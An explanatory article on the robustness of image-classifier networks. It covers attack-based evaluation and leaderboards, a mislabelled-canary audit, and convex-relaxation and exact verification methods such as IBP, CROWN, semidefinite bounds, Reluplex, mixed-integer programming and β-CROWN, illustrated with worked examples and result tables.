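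A drop of 3 points is small compared with the drops for the broken defences. Three of the four attacks also gave similar results, each leaving accuracy between 44.28% and 44.75%, while Square Attack was much weaker and left it at 53.10%. Adding the other three attacks to the most successful one lowered accuracy by only 0.24 points. This is good evidence that most of the network's apparent robustness is real, but it provides no lower bound on robust accuracy.

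An MNIST network from the same evaluation has a proven lower bound on its accuracy under attack. Its developers trained it so that a verifier could prove its robustness, and they proved 93.32% of test images robust at radius 0.3. AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified, so no future attack within that radius can lower the figure by more than 0.64 points. A future attack on the CIFAR-10 network, which has no such bound, could in principle lower its accuracy much further.

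RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes some kinds of defence that only hinder gradient attacks, and its maintainers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. As *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes, it lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, which is the lowest that any accepted evaluation has found.

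*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 entries for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. The top entry, a large network called MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images. The average accuracy under AutoAttack across all entries was 53.44%. The entries dated from 2018 to 2024, so the ranking omits any stronger networks published in 2025 or 2026.

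The leader scores 75.28%, about 31 points higher than the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' network scores at the same radius and under the same test. Some of that gain may not be real, because the leaderboard ranks networks by an upper bound on robust accuracy. A defence that resists AutoAttack but not a tailored attack will rank too high, and such defences are most likely to be near the top.

The gain in robustness also comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the leader was 5.9 points less accurate on these images than the best network trained without regard to attacks. The CIFAR-10 entries were on average 7.59 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture.

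*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) nevertheless lists adversarial training among the few defences that have held up over a decade in which new attacks repeatedly defeated new defences. It also notes that the method scales poorly to larger models and that robustness to one type of change to the input does not carry over to others.

### The canary audit

Jung and Szyller call their deliberately mislabelled training images canaries. Their audit works in three steps:

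1. Train a reference network on the original data. For each training image, compute the margin m between the correct class and the runner-up, and estimate the lowest margin an attacker could reach as m − ε × (the sum of the absolute values of the margin's gradient). Choose the 500 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest estimates, which is 1% of the training set.
2. Relabel each of these images as its runner-up class, without changing any pixels, and adversarially train a new network on the altered data.
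3. Take the canaries that the new network assigns to the false class, and run 20 steps of PGD towards the original class within 8/255.

The audit's 91.10% success rate covers only the 337 canaries (67.40%) whose false labels the network learned. The ordinary attack's 36.82% success rate covers only the test images the network classified correctly.

These percentages measure different weaknesses, because the ordinary attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one, while the audit turns a wrong answer back into the correct one. A misclassified image already counts against robust accuracy, so restoring the correct answer does not lower the upper bound. The network kept 51.31% accuracy under the standard attack on test images, slightly more than the 49.43% of a network trained without canaries.

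Jung and Szyller ran a control that helps to explain the 91.10%. They matched each canary with an ordinary training image of the same class and similar estimated margin, whose label they left unchanged. The network assigned 23.80% of these ordinary images to the runner-up class. PGD restored the correct label for 99.16% of those misclassified images, with smaller changes than the canaries needed. The false labels therefore made the network misclassify more images, but did not make those images easier to restore to the correct label.

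Choosing images near a boundary does not fully explain the result. When Jung and Szyller picked the canaries at random, the recovery rate was still 80% with random false labels and 85.07% with runner-up labels. The network learned only 3% of the random labels and 13.4% of the runner-up labels, so these rates are based on about 15 and 67 images. The simplest explanation is that a wrong answer on a recognisable image is usually unstable, because the rest of the training data favours the right one.

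The audit shows that an average can hide large differences in how stable a network's answers are. PGD already restored 61.13% of the learned canaries at half the standard radius. But the audit does not show that correctly classified images are more vulnerable than the standard test suggests. That would require finding a group of correctly classified images on which attacks succeed unusually often.

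Jung and Szyller also applied the audit to two networks with certificates. The canaries had much smaller certified radii than ordinary images, and some had a radius of zero. No attack restored a canary's original label within a positive certified radius, so the audit contradicted none of the certificates.

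## How can a bound prove that no attack exists?

An attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest margin in the perturbation set. Proving robustness requires a lower bound, a number that the margin cannot fall below. If the lower bound is positive, no attack within the set can succeed.

If the lower bound is zero or less, the network may have an adversarial example, or the bound may just be too loose. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, use "false negative" to mean a robust input that the verifier fails to prove robust. They point out that an incomplete verifier's results do not reveal how many false negatives there are.

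An incomplete verifier's simplified model is called a relaxation. It allows everything the network can do and possibly more, so minimising the margin over it always gives a valid lower bound. Methods differ in how much extra behaviour the relaxation allows and how long the minimisation takes.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit, one layer at a time. Suppose that input j of a layer lies within r_j of a central value c_j. For a unit that computes z = Σ w_j x_j + b, the limits are

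lower limit = Σ w_j c_j + b − Σ |w_j| r_j
upper limit = Σ w_j c_j + b + Σ |w_j| r_j

In the first layer every r_j equals ε, so the last term is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the interval [l, u] into

[max(0, l), max(0, u)]

At the last layer, the verifier subtracts the highest possible score of each wrong class from the lowest possible score of the correct class. The smallest of these differences is the lower bound on the margin.

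In the two-unit network with the constant 2.5, the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from −2 to 2 on the square. After the ReLU, each hidden unit lies between 0 and 2, so the score of B is at most 4 and

m(x) ≥ 2.5 − 4 = −1.5

This bound is negative, so IBP returns "unknown". Each interval is correct on its own, since h₁ reaches 2 at (1, 1) and h₂ reaches 2 at (1, −1). But the two units never reach 2 at the same point, and IBP adds their maximums as if they did.

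IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes it as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation. Because it needs so little, IBP is also useful as part of a training loss.

### The triangle relaxation

To get a tighter bound, the verifier has to keep some record of how each unit depends on the input. The triangle relaxation, which Rüdiger Ehlers proposed in 2017, relates a unit's output h to its pre-activation z, the sum that enters the ReLU. Suppose that z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, then h = z, and if u is at most 0, then h = 0. Both are linear, so they need no relaxation. For an unstable unit, where l is negative and u is positive, the constraints are

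h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

On a graph of h against z, these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. (A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.) Because all the constraints are linear, a linear-programming solver can find the smallest margin they allow.

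### Backward linear bounds

Linear programs are slow to solve for large networks. CROWN, from 2018, and DeepPoly, from 2019, avoid the solver by using only one upper line and one lower line for each unstable unit. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the calculation, which runs from the output back to the input:

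1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output by a linear function of its pre-activation. Where the weight is negative, a large output would lower the margin, so use the upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l). Where the weight is positive, use a lower line αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1.
3. Write the pre-activations as weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
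4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain. The result has the form m(x) ≥ a·x + c, and its minimum over an ℓ∞ set around x₀ is a·x₀ + c − ε Σ|a_j|.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Both hidden units have a negative weight in the margin, which gives

m(x) ≥ 2.5 − [(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1] − [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1] = 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5

This bound is better than IBP's −1.5 because x₂ cancels, but it is still negative. The full triangle relaxation also gives −0.5, since its other two constraints only stop the hidden units from being too small. The true minimum is 0.5. PGD has already found points with that margin, and the proof below shows that no point has a lower one. The input is therefore robust, but none of these three bounds proves it.

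Each unstable unit's upper line depends on its l and u. The verifier computes these limits with a separate backward calculation from each layer, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers.

### Adjustable slopes

Any lower slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some give tighter bounds than others. For example, when z is between −2 and 2, the expression ReLU(z) − z/2 equals |z|/2, so its true minimum is 0. Replacing ReLU(z) with αz turns the expression into (α − ½)z, whose minimum is −2|α − ½|. This bound is −1 when α is 0 or 1, and 0 when α is ½.

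DeepPoly sets each slope to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. This choice depends only on l and u, not on how the rest of the network uses the unit's output. α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables. It computes how the final bound changes with each slope, adjusts all of them to raise the bound, and repeats. Every setting gives a valid bound, so it can stop at any time. Each round requires at least one more backward calculation. In the two-unit network, α-CROWN still returns −0.5 because the calculation uses only the upper lines, which have no adjustable slope.

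### Where the error comes from

At (1, 1) in the example, the pre-activations are 2 and 0. The upper line is exact at z = 2, but at z = 0 it gives 1 where the ReLU gives 0. That one unit accounts for the whole difference between the bound of −0.5 and the true margin of 0.5. For any unstable unit, the upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is

−l·u / (u − l)

A smaller radius narrows the interval, which shrinks the gap. With radius ε, the example's bounds are 2.5 − 4ε for IBP and 2.5 − 3ε for the linear method, while the true minimum is 2.5 − 2ε. IBP can therefore prove robustness at any radius below 0.625 and the linear method at any radius below 0.83, but the network is robust up to 1.25.

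Depth makes the problem worse because, as Salman and colleagues explain, the verifier computes l and u for each layer from the relaxed version of earlier layers. Loose limits in an early layer widen the intervals in the next, which makes its triangles larger and can make stable units unstable. The triangles also ignore dependencies between units in the same layer. In the example, the relaxation allows h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1 at the point (1, 1), although h₂ must be 0 whenever h₁ is 2.

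### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had developed many methods that relax each neuron separately, and they kept finding tighter ones. Salman and colleagues proved that a large family of these methods, including those that solve the problem in its dual form (an equivalent problem with one variable for each constraint), can do no better than the optimal layer-by-layer relaxation. For ReLU networks this is the triangle relaxation with the tightest possible l and u for every neuron.

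They then computed this optimum, which required solving separate linear programs for each neuron and each image, about 100 million in all. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

The table shows accuracies, converted from errors, for three MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units. "Fast linear bound" is a backward method similar to CROWN. The exact solver had a one-hour limit for each problem. The last network's training loss included a linear bound.

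| Training | Radius | Certified by fast linear bound | Certified by optimal relaxation | Certified by exact solver | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.63% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 84.14% |
| With a linear bound | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 86.61% |

On the adversarially trained network, the optimal relaxation proved about 10 percentage points more of the images robust than the fast method did, using vastly more computation, but its result was still almost 46 points below the accuracy under PGD. Undiscovered adversarial examples could in principle account for part of that gap. But the exact solver proved 65.63% of the images robust, so at least 27% of the test set was robust and the relaxation failed to prove it. No method that relaxes neurons one at a time, including α-CROWN, could have proved those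 images robust.

Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius that each method could certify. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest change PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius, and on CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times as large. These ratios come from only ten images per dataset because the searches took so much computation. For comparison, the ratio in the two-unit network is 1.25 / 0.83, or about 1.5.

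The barrier matters much less for the third network in the table, where even the fast bound comes within 5 points of PGD. Salman and colleagues noted that a loose relaxation can still be useful if training produces networks on which it is accurate.

### Constraints on several neurons at once

One way past the barrier is to relax several neurons together. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, introduced a method called k-ReLU that does this for groups of k neurons. One of their examples has the same first layer as the two-unit network. Write z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each ranges from −2 to 2, but they cannot both be large, because on the square

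|z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2

For any z, 2·ReLU(z) − z = |z|. Substituting this for both units gives a constraint that involves both outputs:

2h₁ + 2h₂ − z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2

Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, we get h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ ≤ 2, so m(x) ≥ 0.5. This proves that the network is robust on the whole square. The bound equals the lowest margin that PGD found, so the minimum margin is exactly 0.5.

Finding the constraints is harder for larger groups. The verifier needs the smallest convex set that contains all 2ᵏ on/off combinations of the k neurons, and the time to compute this set can grow exponentially. Singh and colleagues computed the sets exactly only for groups of two or three neurons, and approximated larger groups by combining the constraints of their subsets.

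A verifier called kPoly added these constraints to DeepPoly and used them on images that DeepPoly alone could not prove robust. The next table shows the results on correctly classified images among the first 1,000 in each test set.

| Network | Radius | Correctly classified | DeepPoly: proved, time per image | kPoly: proved, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 units | 0.015 | 950 | 259, 0.9 s | 506, 464 s |
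| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 980 | 158, 3 s | 347, 477 s |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, PGD-trained | 2/255 | 631 | 421, 43 s | 459, 346 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual, trained with a linear bound | 8/255 | 290 | 243, 12 s | 245, 91 s |

Some of the gain in the first row comes from kPoly's exact encoding of one layer in the fully connected networks rather than from joint constraints. The effect of joint constraints is clearer in a comparison on the first 100 images for the small convolutional network. The triangle relaxation proved robustness for 20 of these images, taking 9 seconds per image on average, and the joint constraints proved it for 35.

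The nine-layer network also shows how quickly errors build up with depth. Singh and colleagues measured the volume of the box containing all the outputs the relaxation allows. It was 4.5 × 10¹⁴ when neurons were relaxed one at a time, 5.1 × 10⁷ when they were relaxed in pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ in groups of three.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, took a different approach, which considers products of neurons. They used the fact that h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to three conditions:

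h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) = 0

The last condition requires h to be either 0 or z, and it contains products of variables, which makes the problem hard. Raghunathan and colleagues introduced a new variable for every product of two quantities in the network and arranged these variables in a matrix. All the conditions are linear in the matrix entries. A matrix of true products also has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row, and this requirement is not convex. The relaxation replaces it with the weaker, convex requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which means that its entries are the dot products of some set of vectors.

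In the example, this means that x₁ and x₂ become vectors X₁ and X₂ of length at most 1, and the ordinary value of each is its component along a fixed unit vector e. The vector for h must be perpendicular to its difference from the vector Z for z, so it lies on a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to Z. The largest component along e of any point on that sphere is (e·Z + |Z|)/2. Adding this up for the two units gives

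h₁ + h₂ ≤ e·X₁ + (|X₁ + X₂| + |X₁ − X₂|)/2

The first term is at most 1. The squared lengths |X₁ + X₂|² and |X₁ − X₂|² add up to at most 4, so the second term is at most √2. The bound on the margin is therefore 2.5 − 1 − √2, or about 0.09. This is well below the true value of 0.5 but still positive, so the semidefinite relaxation also proves the example robust.

For a single ReLU, the triangle relaxation is tighter than the semidefinite relaxation, whose advantage comes from considering many units together. Raghunathan and colleagues used the semidefinite relaxation to produce the first useful certificates at radius 0.1 for a moderately sized, adversarially trained MNIST network.

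The drawback is that computing time grows quickly with the size of the network. The matrix has a row for every neuron, so its number of entries grows with the square of the number of neurons. The time for each step of a standard solver grows with the cube of that number, so doubling the number of neurons makes each step about eight times slower.

Since one successful proof is enough for each input, a verifier can try a fast method first and use a slower one only on the inputs the first method fails to certify. Maleki and Adibi tested this on an MNIST network whose robust accuracy was at most 48%. The semidefinite method alone took 156 minutes and certified 22% of the inputs. Running a linear method first cut the total time to 72 minutes and raised the certified share to 36%. Maleki and Adibi attribute the extra certificates mainly to inputs on which the semidefinite solver had failed to converge,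 so a theoretically tighter relaxation can certify fewer inputs when its solver doesn't converge.

### The doubly non-negative relaxation

The semidefinite relaxation does not enforce the fact that the product of two non-negative quantities is also non-negative. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, used this fact by describing each unit with two non-negative numbers, h and h − z, at least one of which is always zero. The matrix of products must then be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. Such matrices are called doubly non-negative.

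Brown and colleagues also showed that the formulation becomes exact under the stricter requirement that the matrix equals BBᵀ for some matrix B with no negative entries. But checking whether a given matrix meets this requirement is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The doubly non-negative relaxation is the tractable approximation that takes the least computation. Its bound always lies between the semidefinite bound and the true minimum, which are 0.09 and 0.5 in the example.

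In August 2026, *(DNN)²* by Zhang, Papalia and colleagues proposed a faster way to solve this relaxation. The method replaces the n-by-n matrix with YYᵀ, where Y has n rows and two columns, so the number of variables grows in proportion to the network's size instead of its square. The new problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum above the global minimum. Such a value is not a valid lower bound and could lead to a false proof of robustness. The method therefore includes a second calculation, which searches for a certificate that the solver has found the global minimum.

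The bound equalled the exact minimum in 95% of tests on networks with random weights, two inputs and one hidden layer of ten units, while the ordinary semidefinite relaxation left large gaps. Across a range of slightly larger networks, the solver found the relaxation's global minimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's shape, and the second calculation never accepted a wrong minimum.

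These networks are tiny. In a separate timing test, a standard solver for the same relaxation ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 units. The new solver scaled much better, but finding a certificate still requires solving a semidefinite problem as large as the original, so the complete procedure does not yet scale. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays accurate on larger, trained networks.

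### A barrier for joint relaxations

Joint constraints proved the two-unit network robust, but they cannot do so for every robust network. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that even an ideal relaxation, which computes the smallest convex set for each whole layer regardless of runtime, can fail. The proofs were checked in the proof assistant Lean.

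Their counterexample has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first hidden layer of two units:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The hidden layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1), and the network's smallest actual output is 1. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the output would be 0, so the relaxation cannot give a lower bound above 0.

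Scaling up the last layer's weights makes the error arbitrarily large. Considering several layers together doesn't fix this unless the relaxation covers the whole network. If it covers any fixed fraction of the layers at a time, Mao and colleagues could separate the two parts of the counterexample by inserting enough layers that merely copy their inputs. Brown and colleagues' exact formulation is consistent with this result because it covers the whole network, which also makes it intractable.

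Mao and colleagues also found that joint relaxations can give exact bounds in cases where single-neuron relaxations cannot. One example is the larger of two numbers, which equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When both inputs are between 0 and 1, the true maximum of this expression is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Earlier research had shown that no ReLU network for this function has exact bounds under any single-neuron relaxation, but a joint relaxation gives the exact maximum.

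For an arbitrary network, a convex relaxation can still give exact bounds if the verifier first splits the problem into enough cases. Mao and colleagues proved that their ideal joint relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron relaxation in the worst case, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. But each case takes longer to bound with the joint relaxation, so the proof is not necessarily faster.

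## How do exact verifiers settle the cases that bounds leave open?

An exact (complete) verifier settles the cases that bounds leave open by dividing each one into subproblems. If a subproblem fixes the on/off state of every unstable unit, a linear program can find its smallest margin exactly. But n unstable units can produce 2ⁿ such subproblems, so an exact verifier is practical only if it can avoid examining most of them.

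### Reluplex

Carlini, Katz and colleagues used the verifier Reluplex to test adversarial training on ten MNIST digits. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The simplex method gives every variable a value and then repairs violated constraints one at a time, including any that an earlier repair violated. If a variable lies outside its limits and no other variable can change to bring it back, the constraints have no solution.

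*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives each unit two variables, the sum z that enters the ReLU and the output h. The algorithm may violate h = ReLU(z) for a while and repair it later, just as the simplex method may temporarily violate a limit on a variable.

The two-unit network with the constant 1.5 illustrates this in simplified form. A counterexample is a point in the square where h₁ + h₂ is at least 1.5. Every variable starts at 0.

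1. The sum h₁ + h₂ is too small, so Reluplex raises h₁ to 1.5.
2. Now h₁ is 1.5 but z₁ is 0, which violates the ReLU. Reluplex raises z₁ to 1.5.
3. Since z₁ must equal x₁ + x₂, Reluplex raises x₁ to its limit of 1 and x₂ to 0.5. This makes z₂ = x₁ − x₂ = 0.5.
4. The output h₂ is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.

All the constraints now hold, and (1, 0.5) is an adversarial example with a margin of −0.5. PGD had the same starting point but never moved from it.

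When the constant is 2.5, there is no counterexample, and the repairs could go on forever. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each unit and, when a unit's count reaches five, splits the problem into one case where that unit is on and one where it is off. Each split also narrows the ranges of other variables, which may determine whether more units are on or off without further splitting.

### The aircraft networks

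Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers wanted to replace the table with 45 networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and it scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

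Most of the properties they checked were rules about this advice, such as not reporting "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved two rules of this kind for all 42 networks to which they applied. It proved another, much harder rule for 41 networks, using about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, and timed out on the other four. It also found an input where one network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table, confirming a fault that had appeared in simulations.

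Reluplex also checked local robustness at five inputs to one network. At one input, it found an adversarial example within a radius of 0.05 and proved that none existed within 0.025. At another, proving robustness took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. On eight simple problems, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three and ran out of time on the rest after four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. It used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could in principle invalidate its proofs.

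Another early verifier, by Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2017), searched a finite set of points in place of the infinite perturbation set. It checked that all the points received the same label, and extended this check through the network layer by layer. The method did not depend on a particular activation function. But as Katz and colleagues noted, its "robust" answers depend on the assumption that the finite set correctly represents the infinite one.

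### Why the problem is hard in general

Katz and colleagues also argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for verification would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of other problems for which none is known. Their argument starts from one of these problems, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause.

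The proof turns any such formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three terms of a clause, the network computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network then adds up the values of y. The total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is satisfied, so deciding whether the output can reach that number also decides whether the formula has a solution.

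The inputs must be exactly or almost exactly 0 or 1 for this to work, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found an error at this point. The units that Katz and colleagues had added to exclude intermediate values actually accept every input between 0 and 1, including 0.5. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof with a different test:

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

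This equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1. They also repaired the other half of the argument, which shows that the problem is in NP. Given the right on/off state for every unit, only a linear program remains, which is solvable in polynomial time.

Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard even for simple networks, including those with a single hidden layer and one output, and those whose weights and biases take only three different values. Limiting the number of ReLUs removes the difficulty because it limits the number of cases.

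### Mixed-integer programming

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, described each unstable unit with a binary variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If z lies between l and u, the constraints are

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·a
h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and z cannot be negative. The encoding is therefore exact. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 turns the encoding into the triangle relaxation from the previous section.

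A mixed-integer solver handles problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Katz and colleagues had seen Gurobi, one such solver, time out whenever it needed to split cases. Tjeng and colleagues nevertheless found their mixed-integer method 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest adversarial change to MNIST images.

Much of the speed came from tight limits l and u. Their program first computed these limits with interval arithmetic, then used slower linear programs only for units that might still be unstable. On one MNIST network, the program took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. The average rose to 58 seconds when they computed the limits over all possible images instead of the perturbation set, and to about 4,600 seconds when they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|.

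Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier under ℓ∞ changes. The table shows their results, converted from errors to accuracies, for one architecture with 4,804 ReLUs. They trained it separately for each radius with a loss that included a linear bound.

| Radius | Previously certified | Exact robust accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
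| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

These results show how often an attack misses an existing adversarial example, which is normally unknown. At radius 0.1, PGD found an adversarial example for about 89% of the images that the network classified correctly but not robustly. At radius 0.4, it found one for only 57% of such images. The linear bound's error also grew with the radius, and at 0.4 it was larger than PGD's.

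### Branch and bound

A mixed-integer solver does not know that its constraints came from a neural network. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that Reluplex and several other verifiers were all versions of branch and bound, an older optimisation method, and that purpose-built versions could be much faster. A typical version for robustness works as follows:

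1. Attack the network within the current case. If the attack finds a point with a negative margin, stop and report the counterexample.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, close the case.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable unit.
4. Split the case into two, one where the unit's sum z is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. The unit is linear in both.
5. Repeat these steps for each new case. If no open cases remain, the network is robust at that input.

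The cases form a tree, and those at the ends of its branches are called leaves. The method is complete if the bound becomes exact once a case has no unstable units left. If the verifier runs out of time with cases still open, it returns "unknown".

Branch and bound can prove the two-unit network robust without the joint constraint from the previous section. With the constant again set to 2.5, PGD finds no margin below 0.5, but the linear bound on the whole square is −0.5, so the verifier has to split, and it splits on the first unit.

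If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0. Only the second unit still needs its upper line, which gives

m(x) ≥ 2.5 − [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1] ≥ 0.5

This is positive, so the case closes. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂, and the bound is

m(x) ≥ 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂) − [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1] = 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂

At (1, 1) this is still −0.5, because the second unit's upper line is too high there. The verifier therefore splits that unit as well:

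- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and m(x) = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.5.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and m(x) = 2.5 − 2x₁, which is also at least 0.5.

The proof is complete with three leaves, even though there are four on/off combinations, because one leaf covers both combinations in which the first unit is off.

Bunel and colleagues compared verifiers on 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex settled 79.26% of them with a limit of two hours each, and their best version of branch and bound settled 98.40% within one hour, partly because it recomputed every unit's bounds l and u after each split. Each case therefore took about 1.8 seconds, compared with 0.3 for Reluplex, but the tighter bounds closed cases much sooner.

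That version split input ranges rather than ReLU states. This is reasonable for five inputs, but halving every pixel's range once in a 784-pixel image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), splitting ReLUs is far more efficient for inputs with many dimensions. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Bunel, Lu and colleagues used ReLU splits to verify convolutional networks on which earlier methods had often failed.

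### Adding the splits to fast bounds

Early versions of branch and bound used a linear-programming solver to bound each case. The solver automatically accounts for a condition such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, but it is slow. A backward linear bound like CROWN's is much faster to compute, and it can treat a split unit as linear. However, it still minimises over the whole perturbation set, even though the case covers only part of it.

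This made no difference in the two-unit network, because every minimum fell at a point that satisfied the splits. But suppose a verifier needs a lower bound on 2x₁ + x₂ in the half of the square where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Ignoring that condition gives a bound of −3, at (−1, −1), which lies outside that half. The true minimum is −1, at (−1, 1).

β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, introduced, corrects this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. In the example, it minimises

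2x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂)

over the whole square. Wherever the condition holds, the extra term can only lower the expression, so the result is a valid lower bound for that half. With β = 0 the bound is −3, and with β = 1 the expression reduces to x₁, which gives the exact answer of −1.

Any non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve β step by step, as α-CROWN does with its slopes, and stop at any time. If l and u stay fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the linear-programming solver. Improving l and u as well can give a better one. The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect impossible combinations of on/off states, because the bound for such a combination grows without limit as β increases. Plain CROWN cannot detect these combinations, so branch and bound that relies on it is not complete.

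β-CROWN runs on graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once. In a test on 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network, an older verifier with a linear-programming solver examined about 1,000 cases per property, took 2,368 seconds on average and ran out of time on 36% of them. β-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases per property, but took only 118 seconds on average and ran out of time on 3%. Bunel and colleagues had gained speed by spending more time on each case, and Wang and colleagues gained it by making each case take less than a thousandth of a second.

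They also compared β-CROWN with kPoly, which relaxes several neurons together, on nine networks. The table covers the four that appeared in the previous section. It gives the number of images proved robust among the first 1,000 in each test set and the average time per image. The last column is an upper limit on the number of robust images, found with PGD.

| Network | kPoly | β-CROWN with branch and bound | Upper limit |
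|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 hidden layers of 200 units | 506, 464 s | 735, 95 s | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 347, 477 s | 727, 7 s | 732 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, PGD-trained | 459, 346 s | 516, 15 s | 550 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, trained with a linear bound | 245, 91 s | 248, 1.6 s | 248 |

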